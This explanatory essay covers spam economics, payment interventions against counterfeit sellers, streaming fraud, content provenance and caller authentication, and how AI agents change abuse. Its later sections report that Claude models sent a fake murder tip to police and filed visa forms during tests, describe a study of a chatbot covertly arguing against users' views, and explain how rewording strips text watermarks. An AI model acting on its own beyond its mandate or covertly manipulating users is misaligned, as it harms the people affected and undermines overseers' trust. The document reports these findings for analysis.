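In 2008 researchers in California infiltrated Storm, a botnet that advertised an online pharmacy, to measure how few people bought from spam. Storm's operators relayed instructions to most of their hijacked computers through other hijacked computers. The researchers infected their own machines, let them become relays, and changed the web links in the instructions that passed through. The botnet sent its spam as usual, but anyone who clicked a changed link reached the researchers' copy of the pharmacy.

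| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Messages that mail servers accepted | about 82.7 million | 24% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 orders, placed over 26 days, would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $8 per million messages. Hiring someone else's botnet cost nearly $80 per million, so the researchers suspected Storm's operators were running the pharmacy campaign themselves. Only about 1.5% of the botnet sent the altered links, so the researchers estimated the whole campaign took in about $7,000 a day.

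These figures come from one campaign and are probably too low. Stefan Savage, one of the lead researchers, explained in ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage On the Spam Payment Trail* (2011) that real spammers replaced their domains quickly to stay ahead of blocklists. His team kept its domains longer, so blocklists probably stopped more of its visitors.

Failed payments can be added to the break-even formula in the same way as blocked messages. If a share *f* of sales fails because the shop can't take the customer's money, then:

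break-even response rate = cost per message / ((1 − f) × profit per sale)

If half the payments fail, the spammer needs twice as many willing customers to complete the same number of sales. To halve Storm's sales in this sample, either filters would have had to stop half of the messages still reaching people, or banks would have had to refuse 14 payments.

### From message to sale

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced everything a spammer needs to turn a message into money. One of their examples, from October 2010, went like this:

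1. **Sender.** A botnet called Grum delivered an email advertising Viagra.
2. **Domain.** The link in it used a Russian domain name that somebody had registered nine days earlier.
3. **Hosting.** A computer in China told the customer's browser where to find the site, and another in Brazil supplied the pages.
4. **Shop.** The site belonged to an affiliate programme, a business that runs online shops and pays spammers a commission, typically 30% to 50%, on the sales they bring in.
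5. **Bank.** The customer entered her card details on a separate payment page, and a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money for the shop.
6. **Delivery.** Ten days later the pills arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

To find out which of these were scarce, Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly 969 million links from spam over three months. They focused on medicines, fake luxury goods and counterfeit software, which 45 programmes and shop brands sold through about 69,000 domains. They also tried to buy 120 items with specially issued Visa cards. Banks authorised 76 of the payments, and the card records identified the shop's bank each time. The shops used only 13 banks, and three of these handled payment for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam.

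That 95% is a share of the spam, not of the sales. It also assumes that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, which nearly all the test purchases supported. The other links in the chain were much easier to replace:

| Link | Alternatives in 2010 | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | About 900 companies selling domain names | Minutes and a few dollars |
| Hosting | Thousands of providers and millions of hijacked computers | Quick, from about $30 a month |
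| Bank | Few banks willing to take such clients | Days or weeks, and possibly the loss of funds at the old bank |
| Delivery | 13 suppliers seen, probably many more | Probably easy |

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains why banks were so hard to replace. If a shop disappears, its bank has to refund customers who dispute their payments. Banks therefore charge risky shops higher fees and commonly hold back 10% of the shops' revenue for 90 to 180 days. A programme with sales of $1 million a month could have $600,000 held back, and it might lose all of it if the bank closed the account.

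But other banks besides these three were available. Over about two years, McCoy and colleagues found 25 banks that handled such payments for more than a brief trial. When a Latvian bank dropped nearly all these clients in February 2011, the trade continued through other banks.

### What complaints achieved

Levchenko and colleagues had suggested that American card issuers refuse payments to a list of banks that served spammers. Instead, the owners of the counterfeited brands began to complain about individual accounts, using card-network rules that Visa tightened in June 2011. The process worked roughly like this:

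1. A brand owner orders its own product from a suspicious shop.
2. The card record identifies the shop's account and bank.
3. The brand owner sends the evidence to the card network, which tells the bank to deal with the account or face fines.
4. The bank closes the account, usually within 30 days of the complaint.

McCoy and colleagues placed 429 successful orders with 40 programmes and learned when brand owners had complained about many of the programmes' accounts. Whenever a programme stopped using an account, the researchers checked what happened to their next order.

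| Next order | After no complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Paid through a new bank | 45% | 69% |
| No successful payment | 18% | 21% |

Complaints were therefore followed by many more changes of bank but hardly any more failed payments. For counterfeit software, the next order from a programme failed in 38% of cases after a complaint, compared with 18% otherwise. For medicines, the failure rate was lower after a complaint, at 13% compared with 18%. The 38% represents only six of 16 accounts, so much of the difference for software could be chance. Some orders may also have failed because shops had learned to recognise the researchers and refused to sell to them.

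The table covers only one lost account at a time, so it doesn't show the effect of losing several in a row. One medicine programme, PharmCash, had accounts at banks in Mauritius and Georgia when complaints arrived in November 2011. It lost both accounts within two months. It then opened another account at each bank, lost those after more complaints, and moved to two banks in China.

A large software company kept up this kind of pressure on every programme that sold counterfeit software. It complained about their existing accounts and then about each new one they opened. One programme told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for another bank. One forum member said the trade was in decline, and a week later someone announced in another post that all the software programmes had closed.

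McCoy and colleagues credit this persistence for the campaign's success. Even a bank that specialises in risky clients has no reason to accept one whose account is certain to bring complaints and fines. Complaints about medicines were less thorough, and the medicine trade was larger and more profitable. The explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on one campaign and on what sellers wrote about it. That same month, a Baltic banking crisis also hit one of the four banks the software programmes relied on, which must have made replacements harder to find.

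A test purchase cost brand owners a few tens of dollars, while a programme forced to leave its bank could forfeit more than $1 million. Neither study measured whether people received less spam, but Edwards and colleagues linked a later drop to the new card rules.

### How merchants adapted

Some programmes tried to stop investigators from completing purchases. Fourteen medicine programmes telephoned customers to confirm orders, and some asked for a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. These checks also drove away real customers. One spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through after his programme began demanding photo identification. Other programmes accepted orders only from existing customers, although repeat orders made up only about 30% of sales at pharmacies studied earlier.

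A more effective response was to stop selling the complaining company's products. Two programmes that sold software did this and kept their banks, because only a brand's owner could complain about copies of it. Programmes that sold medicine began to replace the name Viagra with the generic name, sildenafil, but customers looking for Viagra might not recognise that name.

Programmes also disguised what they were selling. In 2010 nearly 90% of medicine payments carried the correct category code, but by mid-2012 about 70% carried a false one, such as groceries. One programme that sold software took payments through a Spanish car-rental agency's account. These arrangements were fragile because a bank that noticed the false description could close the account without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

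These changes lost merchants customers who had already decided to buy, whereas a spammer who rewords a message to get past a filter may lose only a few readers. The controls may also have burdened honest businesses. Visa classed all online pharmacies as high-risk, and new accounts for them became extremely hard to get. McCoy and colleagues did not count how many lawful pharmacies were affected.

### Did cryptocurrency remove the bottleneck?

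Bitcoin has no central company that can close an account, so it offered spammers a possible way around payment intervention. Some programmes that sold software tried accepting it in 2012 and, by all accounts, failed. Their customers were used to paying by card and could buy elsewhere.

A larger test in 2015 targeted booter services, which charge a fee to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Researchers posed as customers to identify the services' PayPal accounts, and PayPal closed them. Krebs on Security (2015) reported that the share of services still active fell from 70–80% to a low of about 10%, and that their PayPal accounts lasted about 3.5 days on average. It also reported that several services switched to Bitcoin but lost many of their customers.

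Researchers could see the income of vDOS, one of the largest services, because its database later leaked. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, found that vDOS had earned more than $597,000 in two years. According to PYMNTS, its monthly revenue peaked at over $42,000 just before PayPal acted and had fallen to just over $20,000 by its last full month. Their *Undermining Cybercrime* found that customers who had paid through PayPal or similar services were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. The intervention probably cost vDOS about half its income, but the service kept running until the authorities arrested its operators in 2016. More people know how to use cryptocurrency today, so a similar service would probably lose fewer customers.

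Cryptocurrency works much better for criminals whose victims have no choice but to pay. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang et al., 2015) describes the trade in fake antivirus software, which frightened people into paying $60 to $80 by card to remove viruses they didn't have. The trade took in about $130 million between 2008 and 2010, then collapsed in 2011 when banks and police froze its payments and dismantled a botnet that distributed the software. It is impossible to tell which measure mattered more.

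Criminals then turned to ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. The criminals behind one version, CryptoLocker, demanded $100 to $400 in Bitcoin or prepaid vouchers and earned an estimated $3 million. People who have lost all their files have a strong reason to learn how to buy Bitcoin, whereas someone shopping for cheap pills may give up. Thomas and colleagues point out that the authorities can still act against the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

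### Songs that nobody played

Streaming services pay royalties based on how often a song is played, so a fraudster can earn money from them without finding any customers. Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, used up to 10,000 automated accounts at a time to play his own songs and collected more than $8 million, according to *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026). *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison* (Cowen, 2026) reports that the scheme ran from 2017 to 2024 and that prosecutors said AI had generated most of the songs.

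Smith's accounts played songs 80.9 million times in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Spread evenly over 100 songs, that would have been more than 800,000 plays each, which somebody would surely have noticed. Over 200,000 songs, it comes to about 400 each. AI made the fraud easier to hide by making songs almost free to produce. The accounts were harder to disguise, since 10,000 of them would have had to play about 270 songs a day each.

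A distributor, a company that delivers music to streaming services, flagged Smith's plays as abuse in March 2018. He kept collecting royalties for six more years, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). The streaming services were in a better position to stop payment than Visa had been, because they could see the plays and paid the royalties themselves.

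The streaming services' incentives may explain part of the delay, since the royalties came from a pool shared with other musicians. Suppose a service divides $1 million among 200 million plays, so that each earns half a cent. If a fraudster adds 10 million fake plays, the service still pays out $1 million, but the fraudster collects about $47,600 of it and everyone else's income falls by nearly 5%.

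In October 2026 a court sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison, the US Department of Justice announced in *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for nearly four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026). He also has to give back $8 million. Stereogum's *Botter Sentenced To Prison In First Criminal Streaming Fraud Case* (2026) describes the prosecution as the first of its kind. The sentence may discourage others, but withholding his royalties in 2018 would have stopped most of the fraud years earlier.

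Withholding royalties also doesn't require anyone to work out whether a song is AI-made, because the fraud is the fake listening. A service could copy the banks and hold back part of a new account's royalties for several months while it checks the plays. Honest newcomers would then wait longer for their money, and they would need a way to appeal because anyone can point automated accounts at someone else's song.

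### Advertising and payments to creators

Advertising networks have long refused to pay for fake clicks. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment with decoy advertisements in which 22% of the clicks were fake, and each network failed to catch between 10% and 25% of those. A fraudster who is paid for only a tenth to a quarter of his clicks needs four to ten times as many to earn the same money. That is a serious obstacle if he has to buy each click, but a botnet can supply more at almost no cost. The ZeroAccess botnet was still earning about $100,000 a day from some 1.9 million hijacked computers, or roughly five cents per machine, before Microsoft acted against it.

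Checking for fake clicks doesn't help against a page of worthless AI text that real people visit. An advertising network has to judge that the page itself doesn't deserve payment, much as a search engine does when it demotes a content farm. Demotion reduces visits, and withdrawing advertising reduces what each visit earns. But the network, like Google with eHow, loses income if it drops a page that draws real visitors.

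Similarly, video and social-media platforms that share advertising revenue with their users can stop paying an account that mass-produces videos but leave the videos online. An honest creator penalized by mistake then loses income but can still reach viewers. This discourages only people who post for the advertising revenue, not those who use the videos to sell a course or advertise a shop. Some software projects have gone further and stopped paying anyone for bug reports, which removes the reward for real reports as well as invented ones.

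### Abuse that needs no customers

Cutting off payment has little effect on people who aren't trying to make money from their audience. Thomas and colleagues mention more than 25,000 fake accounts that drowned out online discussion of alleged fraud in Russia's parliamentary elections. At the $1 to $20 per thousand they list for fake Twitter accounts, that many would have cost between $25 and $500. Payment companies could refuse to serve the sellers, but a political group can easily find another way to pay a few hundred dollars.

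A harasser who sends someone thousands of abusive messages may not expect to earn anything. A job-seeker who sends AI-written pull requests to software projects to fill out his résumé does hope to profit, but the money would come later, as a salary from an employer who may not know how he got his experience, and no bank would have a reason to stop that payment.

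## What can proof of origin establish?

Proof of origin doesn't depend on the sender's motive, so it could also help against abuse that has no payments to cut off. It gives the recipient something to check, but people often conclude more from the result than it supports.

Suppose a newspaper receives an email with a photograph of a flooded street, supposedly taken that morning in Valencia. The picture editor may want to know who sent it, whether it came from a camera or an image generator, whether anyone has altered it since, and whether the caption is true. Email authentication can help identify the sender by tying the message to a domain. A signature from the camera can help show that a camera took the photograph and whether anyone altered it later. No provenance system can confirm the caption, because a genuine, unaltered photograph of a burst water main would pass every check even if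 the caption described it as a flood.

### Signed metadata

The main standard for pictures, video and sound comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Content Credentials* (C2PA, 2026), its technical specification, describes a process that goes roughly like this for a photograph:

1. When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera records facts about the picture, such as the time and the camera model.
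2. It computes a hash of the image, as a passport office does for the data on a chip, and signs the hash and the facts with a private key. The signed record, called a manifest, travels inside the image file.
3. If the photographer crops the picture, her editing program makes a new manifest when she exports the file. This one lists the edits, refers back to the camera's manifest, and has a new hash and the program's own signature.
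4. A reader's software computes the hash again. If it doesn't match the signed one, someone has changed the picture since the last signature.
5. The software also checks the signature and whether the signer's certificate comes from an issuer it trusts.

An image generator can sign its output in the same way, with a statement that AI made it.

According to C2PA, trust in a manifest rests on the identity of the signer. A valid manifest therefore shows that a particular company's camera or program signed certain claims, which may be false. In September 2025 a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III camera would sign an image it had not captured, and Nikon had to revoke the certificates it had issued. The recorded history can also have gaps, because C2PA recommends making manifests only at significant moments, such as creation or export, and programs that don't support the standard don't record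 their edits.

A manifest can also be lost without anyone trying to deceive, and this happens easily. Social networks usually compress the pictures people upload, and many drop the attached data. A screenshot never copies it. The reader then has no signed origin, list of edits or hash to compare, and the picture looks just like one that never had a manifest.

C2PA's remedy is to hide a watermark in the image, or to store a fingerprint of how the image looks, so that software can find a copy of the manifest in a database. Both can survive compression because they tolerate small changes. For the same reason, they can recover an image's history but cannot prove that this copy is unaltered.

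### Watermarks in text

Anyone who copies a paragraph into an email leaves the metadata behind, so a mark that is meant to survive has to be in the choice of words. In 2023 researchers at the University of Maryland published a scheme, since much imitated, that makes a language model favour certain words:

1. Before the model picks a word, the software uses the previous word and a secret key to choose a random part of the vocabulary as favoured words. The list is different after each word.
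2. The software slightly raises the favoured words' chances. If several words would fit, the model now tends to pick a favoured one. If only one word fits, the model still picks it.
3. To test a text, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the favoured words.

A person who knows nothing of the lists will use favoured words about as often as chance predicts. The detector measures how far a text departs from that:

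z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here *T* is the number of words, *g* is the number of favoured ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that the software favours when it chooses each word. Suppose a text has 200 words, γ is 0.5, and 130 of the words are favoured. We would expect 100 by chance, so *z* is 30 / √50, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 human-written texts of that length would score that high.

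Short texts are much harder to judge. If 13 words out of 20 are favoured, the share is still 65%, but *z* is only 1.3, and about 13% of human texts would score at least that high by chance. Rewriting also weakens the mark. If someone rewrites the second half of the 200-word text, the expected count falls to 115 and *z* to 2.1. A "humanizer" like the one Karr and colleagues used would probably remove most of the evidence.

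Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024 with a related method called SynthID. In a test on nearly 20 million answers, Google found that users rated watermarked and unwatermarked text about equally. OpenAI had also built a text watermark but did not release it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that nearly a third of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed would use the product less if it had a watermark and a rival's did not. A company may therefore lose customers if it watermarks its text and its rivals don't, which is an argument for requiring every company to do it.

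Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that 82 organisations had signed the relevant part of a European code of practice by August 2026, and that Anthropic had promised to make its content detectable. But anyone can download an open model and run it without a watermark. A text with no watermark may have been written by a person, generated by a model that doesn't add one, or generated with a watermark that was later removed by rewording.

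### Do platforms show the labels?

Most people will never inspect a manifest, so they depend on social networks to read it and display a label. Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested this in October 2025 by posting 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five had promised to label such content, but they labelled only 169 of the posts, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators.

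Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items. According to its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

Labels went missing for several reasons. Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA data to images from its own AI website. It used an older metadata field instead. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, found in *AI disclosure on social media* that Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. An Adobe executive also told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally, without showing it to users.

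The audits used well-known generators and ordinary uploads. Content from someone trying to avoid a label would presumably go unlabelled more often, so these figures are probably an upper bound on how well labelling works.

### What the labelling laws require

China, the European Union and California now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce.

| Place | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
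|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI services and platforms | Add visible labels and hidden marks; platforms must check for the marks and tell users | 1 September 2025 |
| EU | AI providers | Mark images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them | 2 August 2026 (older systems: 2 December 2026) |
| EU | Organisations that use AI | Disclose deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
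| California | AI providers with over 1 million monthly users | Put hidden marks in images, video and audio; offer visible labels and a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Large online platforms | Show provenance data and keep it attached | 1 January 2027 |
| California | Camera makers | Offer to record provenance data | 1 January 2028 |

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a July amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. Of these duties, only the marking of output from systems already on the market got extra time, until 2 December, according to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal* (2026). The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

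California postponed the start of its AI Transparency Act from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms at the same time, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) says platforms must detect standard provenance data, display it, let users inspect it, and not strip it out. If they comply, the failures that Indicator found should become less common in 2027.

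The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) provides for a detection tool that covers images, video and audio, so it does nothing about AI-written emails, reviews or pull requests. The European rule does cover text, but it exempts AI that only helps with standard editing or leaves the user's meaning largely unchanged. China's rule also covers text, though a service may leave off the visible label if a user asks, provided it keeps a record for at least six months. Chinese platforms must also warn users that a file is AI-generated if it carries a hidden mark, possibly AI-generated if its uploader declares it to be, and suspected of being AI-generated if it only looks artificial.

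Many companies were not ready when the European and Californian rules took effect. In August 2026 Indicator and the human-rights group WITNESS looked for detection tools from 13 large providers and found none from seven of them. Only one of the tools they found recognised every test image from its own company's generator. Even if every provider offered a perfect tool, each would recognise only its own company's output, so an editor with a picture of unknown origin would have to try them one after another.

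### Credentials for people and agents

Marks on content reveal nothing about how many senders are behind it. In 2024 a group of researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities proposed personhood credentials, a modern version of Friedman and Resnick's one-per-person identifier. They could work like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already hold one of its credentials.
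2. Her phone creates a secret key, and the issuer signs a credential for that key without seeing the key itself.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone shows mathematically that it holds a valid credential but does not reveal which one.
4. The phone also computes a code from the secret key and the website's name. The code stays the same on each visit but is different on every other website.

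The website's operator can tell that the issuer accepted the person behind the account, but cannot see her name or match her code with the one she uses on another website. If the operator bans her code, she cannot simply return under a new one.

Who is left out depends on who issues the credential. A government can use its existing records, but the World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have good reason to fear their government. A company called World scans irises instead and needs no documents. Courts or regulators in several countries, including Spain and Kenya, have ordered it to stop scanning or delete data.

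People can also rent out their credentials, as Amazon customers did with their reviewing accounts. If a credential rents for $5 and a website bans it after 100 abusive messages, each message costs an extra 5 cents. That is $50 per thousand, over 1,600 times the price of botnet spam. It would end most bulk advertising, but a fraudster who expects to take thousands of dollars from one victim would still pay it. The credential also doesn't show that its holder wrote anything, since she may have let an AI agent use her account.

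An AI agent can identify its operator by signing each request it makes, much as a mail server signs email under DKIM. The operator publishes the public key on its website. Internet engineers have been developing this method since 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests this way in the same year. The signature shows that OpenAI operates the agent, but not which customer gave the instructions or what the customer wants. Visa's scheme for shopping agents builds on the same method and can also pass on information about the customer.

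Anyone with a domain can publish a key, so websites still need a reputation system, as mail providers do. An honest programmer who runs an agent from her own computer can also sign its requests, but her domain will be unknown to most websites.

### How caller authentication worked out

American telephone companies have already tried proof of origin on a very large scale. Robocalls are automatically dialled calls with a recorded or artificial voice, and many of those behind scams displayed a false number, often one from the recipient's own area. Congress responded in 2019 with a law that required caller authentication, and large phone companies had to install a system called STIR/SHAKEN by June 2021. FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how it handles a call:

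1. The caller's phone company grades what it knows. It gives an A if it knows the customer and his right to use the number, a B if it knows only the customer, and a C if it knows neither.
2. It puts the number, the grade and its own name in a signed record that travels with the call.
3. The companies that pass the call along are supposed to keep the record attached.
4. The recipient's phone company checks the signature with a public key. It can then block the call, label it as likely spam or let it ring as usual.

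Only authorised companies can get the certificates needed to sign calls. But the A grade doesn't depend on why someone is calling, so a scammer who rents a genuine number can qualify for it. In December 2025 the FCC (2025) said robocallers had got round the protections by using the many internet-calling companies with access to real numbers.

Coverage also grew slowly. The system works only on internet-based networks, so a call that crosses an older line loses its signature, just as a photograph can lose its manifest on a social network. Murray, Tracy and Mela (2025), in *Ringing in Our Fears 2025*, found that 44% of the 9,242 companies in the FCC's database had fully installed the system, down from 47% a year earlier. Many of these companies are tiny, so the share of calls matters more. The share of calls that arrived with a signature was 38.0% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from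 September 2025* (2025) and 54.8% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells authentication software and gets its figures from hundreds of phone companies that use it.

The call-blocking company YouMail has estimated the number of robocalls for years, and its figures include lawful ones such as appointment reminders.

| Year | Robocalls to US consumers |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 47.8 billion |
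| 2019 | 58.5 billion |
| 2023 | 55.1 billion |
| 2024 | 52.8 billion |
| 2025 | 52.5 billion |

The earliest figure comes from AARP (2020), an organisation for older Americans, and the others come from later AARP reports and YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Nearly 4.4 Billion Robocalls in December* (2025). Robocall volume has stayed between about 50 and 55 billion a year since 2021 (Telecompetitor, *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*), below the 2019 peak but above the 2018 level.

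The trend in unwanted calls is less clear. Murray and colleagues report that scam and telemarketing robocalls rose from 2.14 billion a month in 2024 to 2.56 billion a month in the first nine months of 2025, slightly above the 2019 average. But AARP's breakdown from the time works out at about 2.8 billion a month for 2019, so the number may have fallen a little since then. WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) says that unwanted calls were declining by October 2026, although victims of scam calls lost an average of $3,973 in the first half of the year, up from $3,690 a year earlier.

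Signatures give some information about whether a call is a robocall. In August 2026, robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls in TransNexus's data, 1.6% of calls with an A and 7.8% of calls with a C. Since about a third of all calls had an A, roughly one robocall in six must have had one. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. Phone companies grade their own customers, and a company that earns money from robocallers has little reason to be strict.

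The signature may be most useful for tracing calls. It identifies the company that let a call onto the network, which makes that company quicker to find, according to STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the system. The FCC's order against the car-warranty robocallers shows how much blocking can achieve once investigators know where calls come from. However, few companies lose the right to sign because of the calls they carry. In 2025 the body's administrator revoked the authorisation of 99 companies for not paying their fees and another 99 for not supplying data. It revoked only seven authorisations after the FCC removed more than 2,000 deficient filings from its database, partly because many of the companies that made those filings were not in the system or soon filed again.

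In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter rules for awarding grades and for cutting off companies that enable illegal calls. The proposal treats the signers' incentives as the weak point and leaves the cryptography mostly unchanged.

### What does a missing label prove?

The main objection to provenance is that abusers won't label their work. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 images uploaded to a platform are AI-made, and 200 of those are deceptive and come from tools that add no mark. If the platform correctly labels the other 1,800, 8,200 images remain unlabelled. The deceptive images make up 2.4% of these, compared with 2% of all uploads. Labelling every honest AI image therefore does almost nothing to expose the deceptive ones, and it may make them more convincing if viewers assume that unlabelled images are real.

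Supporters of provenance reply that it should instead be used to verify honest senders, with everything else trusted less. An abuser can leave off a signature but can't forge a news agency's without its key. This approach can work when nearly all honest senders sign. Most honest senders were authenticating their mail to Gmail years before Google required it, so Google could make the rule without shutting out many of them. Telephone companies are far from that point. By TransNexus's figures, about 45% of calls still arrived unsigned in August 2026, and roughly 96% of these were not robocalls. Blocking all unsigned calls would have stopped a few scammers but also a great many legitimate callers, such as doctors and relatives.

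Distrusting unsigned items also harms people who have good reasons not to sign. A witness who films police violence may not want to attach anything that could identify her or her phone, and her video may be more important than most signed ones. An editor can still compare it with other footage or call people near the scene, but that takes time that provenance was supposed to save.

A missing signature is strong evidence only when the recipient had reason to expect one. If a bank has a DMARC policy of "reject", an unauthenticated message in its name is almost certainly fake or broken. If an agency always attaches a manifest to its photographs, a photograph of theirs without one also deserves suspicion, provided no platform has removed it. But a stranger hasn't committed to signing anything, so the recipient of a stranger's unsigned email, photograph or pull request still has to judge the item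 itself.

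## What do AI agents change?

An AI agent can write a different message to each person, answer replies, keep up an invented identity for months, and fill in forms on websites. People could always do these things, but paying them to do so a million times cost too much. Several older countermeasures worked partly because of that expense.

### Four assumptions that agents weaken

Crude bulk mail is easy to filter because the copies look alike. Spammers already use AI to vary the wording, and an agent can go further by writing about each recipient's job or town. The messages may still share a link, a sending machine or a bank account, so filters that check more than the wording are still somewhat useful.

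Before AI, a fraudster could email a million people overnight but needed staff to answer the replies, so their time limited how many conversations he could hold. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI will help scammers overcome this limit, and cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations. A sensible reply from a stranger therefore no longer shows that a person spent time on it.

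Reputation systems depend on a good record taking effort to build. An agent can build one on a thousand accounts at once by posting harmless comments until each account has a history. But it can't make the accounts age faster, and someone still has to obtain them.

AI agents can fill in web forms sensibly, which websites that take forms from the public have assumed software can't do. Agents also often pass the CAPTCHAs meant to stop them. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that Claude models filed visa forms during tests by Anthropic, their developer. An office that receives such a form can't assume that anyone wanted what it requests.

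### What an agent's message costs

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A 300-word message is about 400 tokens and costs one cent to write at $25 per million tokens. Small models cost much less, but an agent that first reads about each recipient uses many more tokens than the message contains. One cent is therefore a round assumption, and the table also gives break-even response rates for other costs.

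| Message | Cost each | Needed if a sale yields $50 | Needed if a fraud yields $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet spam | $0.00003 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 167 million |
| Tailored, small model | $0.001 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| Tailored, as assumed above | $0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Tailored, with research | $0.10 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Cheap postal letter | $0.25 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |

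At one cent, a tailored message costs more than 300 times as much as botnet spam, so it has to draw far more responses. The Storm botnet got one order for every 12.4 million messages. A pharmacy that switched to tailored messages would need a response rate about 2,500 times as high to break even, which seems unlikely for cheap pills. A fraudster who takes $5,000 from each victim would need only about 25 times Storm's rate, which tailored messages might achieve. Agents therefore make the most difference to frauds that already pay well but used to need a person to write each message.

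The higher cost also changes how well the older measures work. If filters stop 99% of the tailored messages, the fraudster needs one victim for every 5,000 people he reaches, which is hard but perhaps not impossible. The seller of $50 goods would need one buyer in 50. A charge of one cent per message, by contrast, would multiply a botnet spammer's costs by more than 300 but only double the costs of a sender who already pays a cent for each message.

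AI saves more on conversations. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and exchanged about six and a half rounds of messages. At the same price, those replies would cost about 6 cents, or perhaps 10 cents if the model rereads the conversation before each one. The ordinary people in the study earned £12 an hour, so paying one for a typical 14-minute conversation would cost £2.80, or roughly $3.70. If a sale yields $50, a seller who pays people to chat needs a sale from about one conversation in 13 to break even, while one who uses AI needs one in 500. Criminals may pay their staff less, but probably not as little as 10 cents for a quarter of an hour.

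### How persuasive are agents?

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders' effects in the table are relative to people who had chatted about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
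|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote much longer ones in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Persuasion correlated more closely with the total number of claims than with the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. A platform might remove much of an agent's advantage in each conversation by capping the length and speed of messages, but the agent could still hold thousands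 of conversations at once.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat with an AI, a chat with a professional fundraiser or a chat about something unrelated. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7. The fundraisers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23. Their pay was set high to get their best work, and gifts were limited to £1, so the results are a poor guide to what either would earn on the street.

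The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later, and its effect on giving was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters to a political campaign, whose voters have to remember the conversation on election day, but less to a fraudster, who needs the victim to stay persuaded only until the payment goes through.

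In everyday use, AI may have much less chance to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. Another group used a neutral chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

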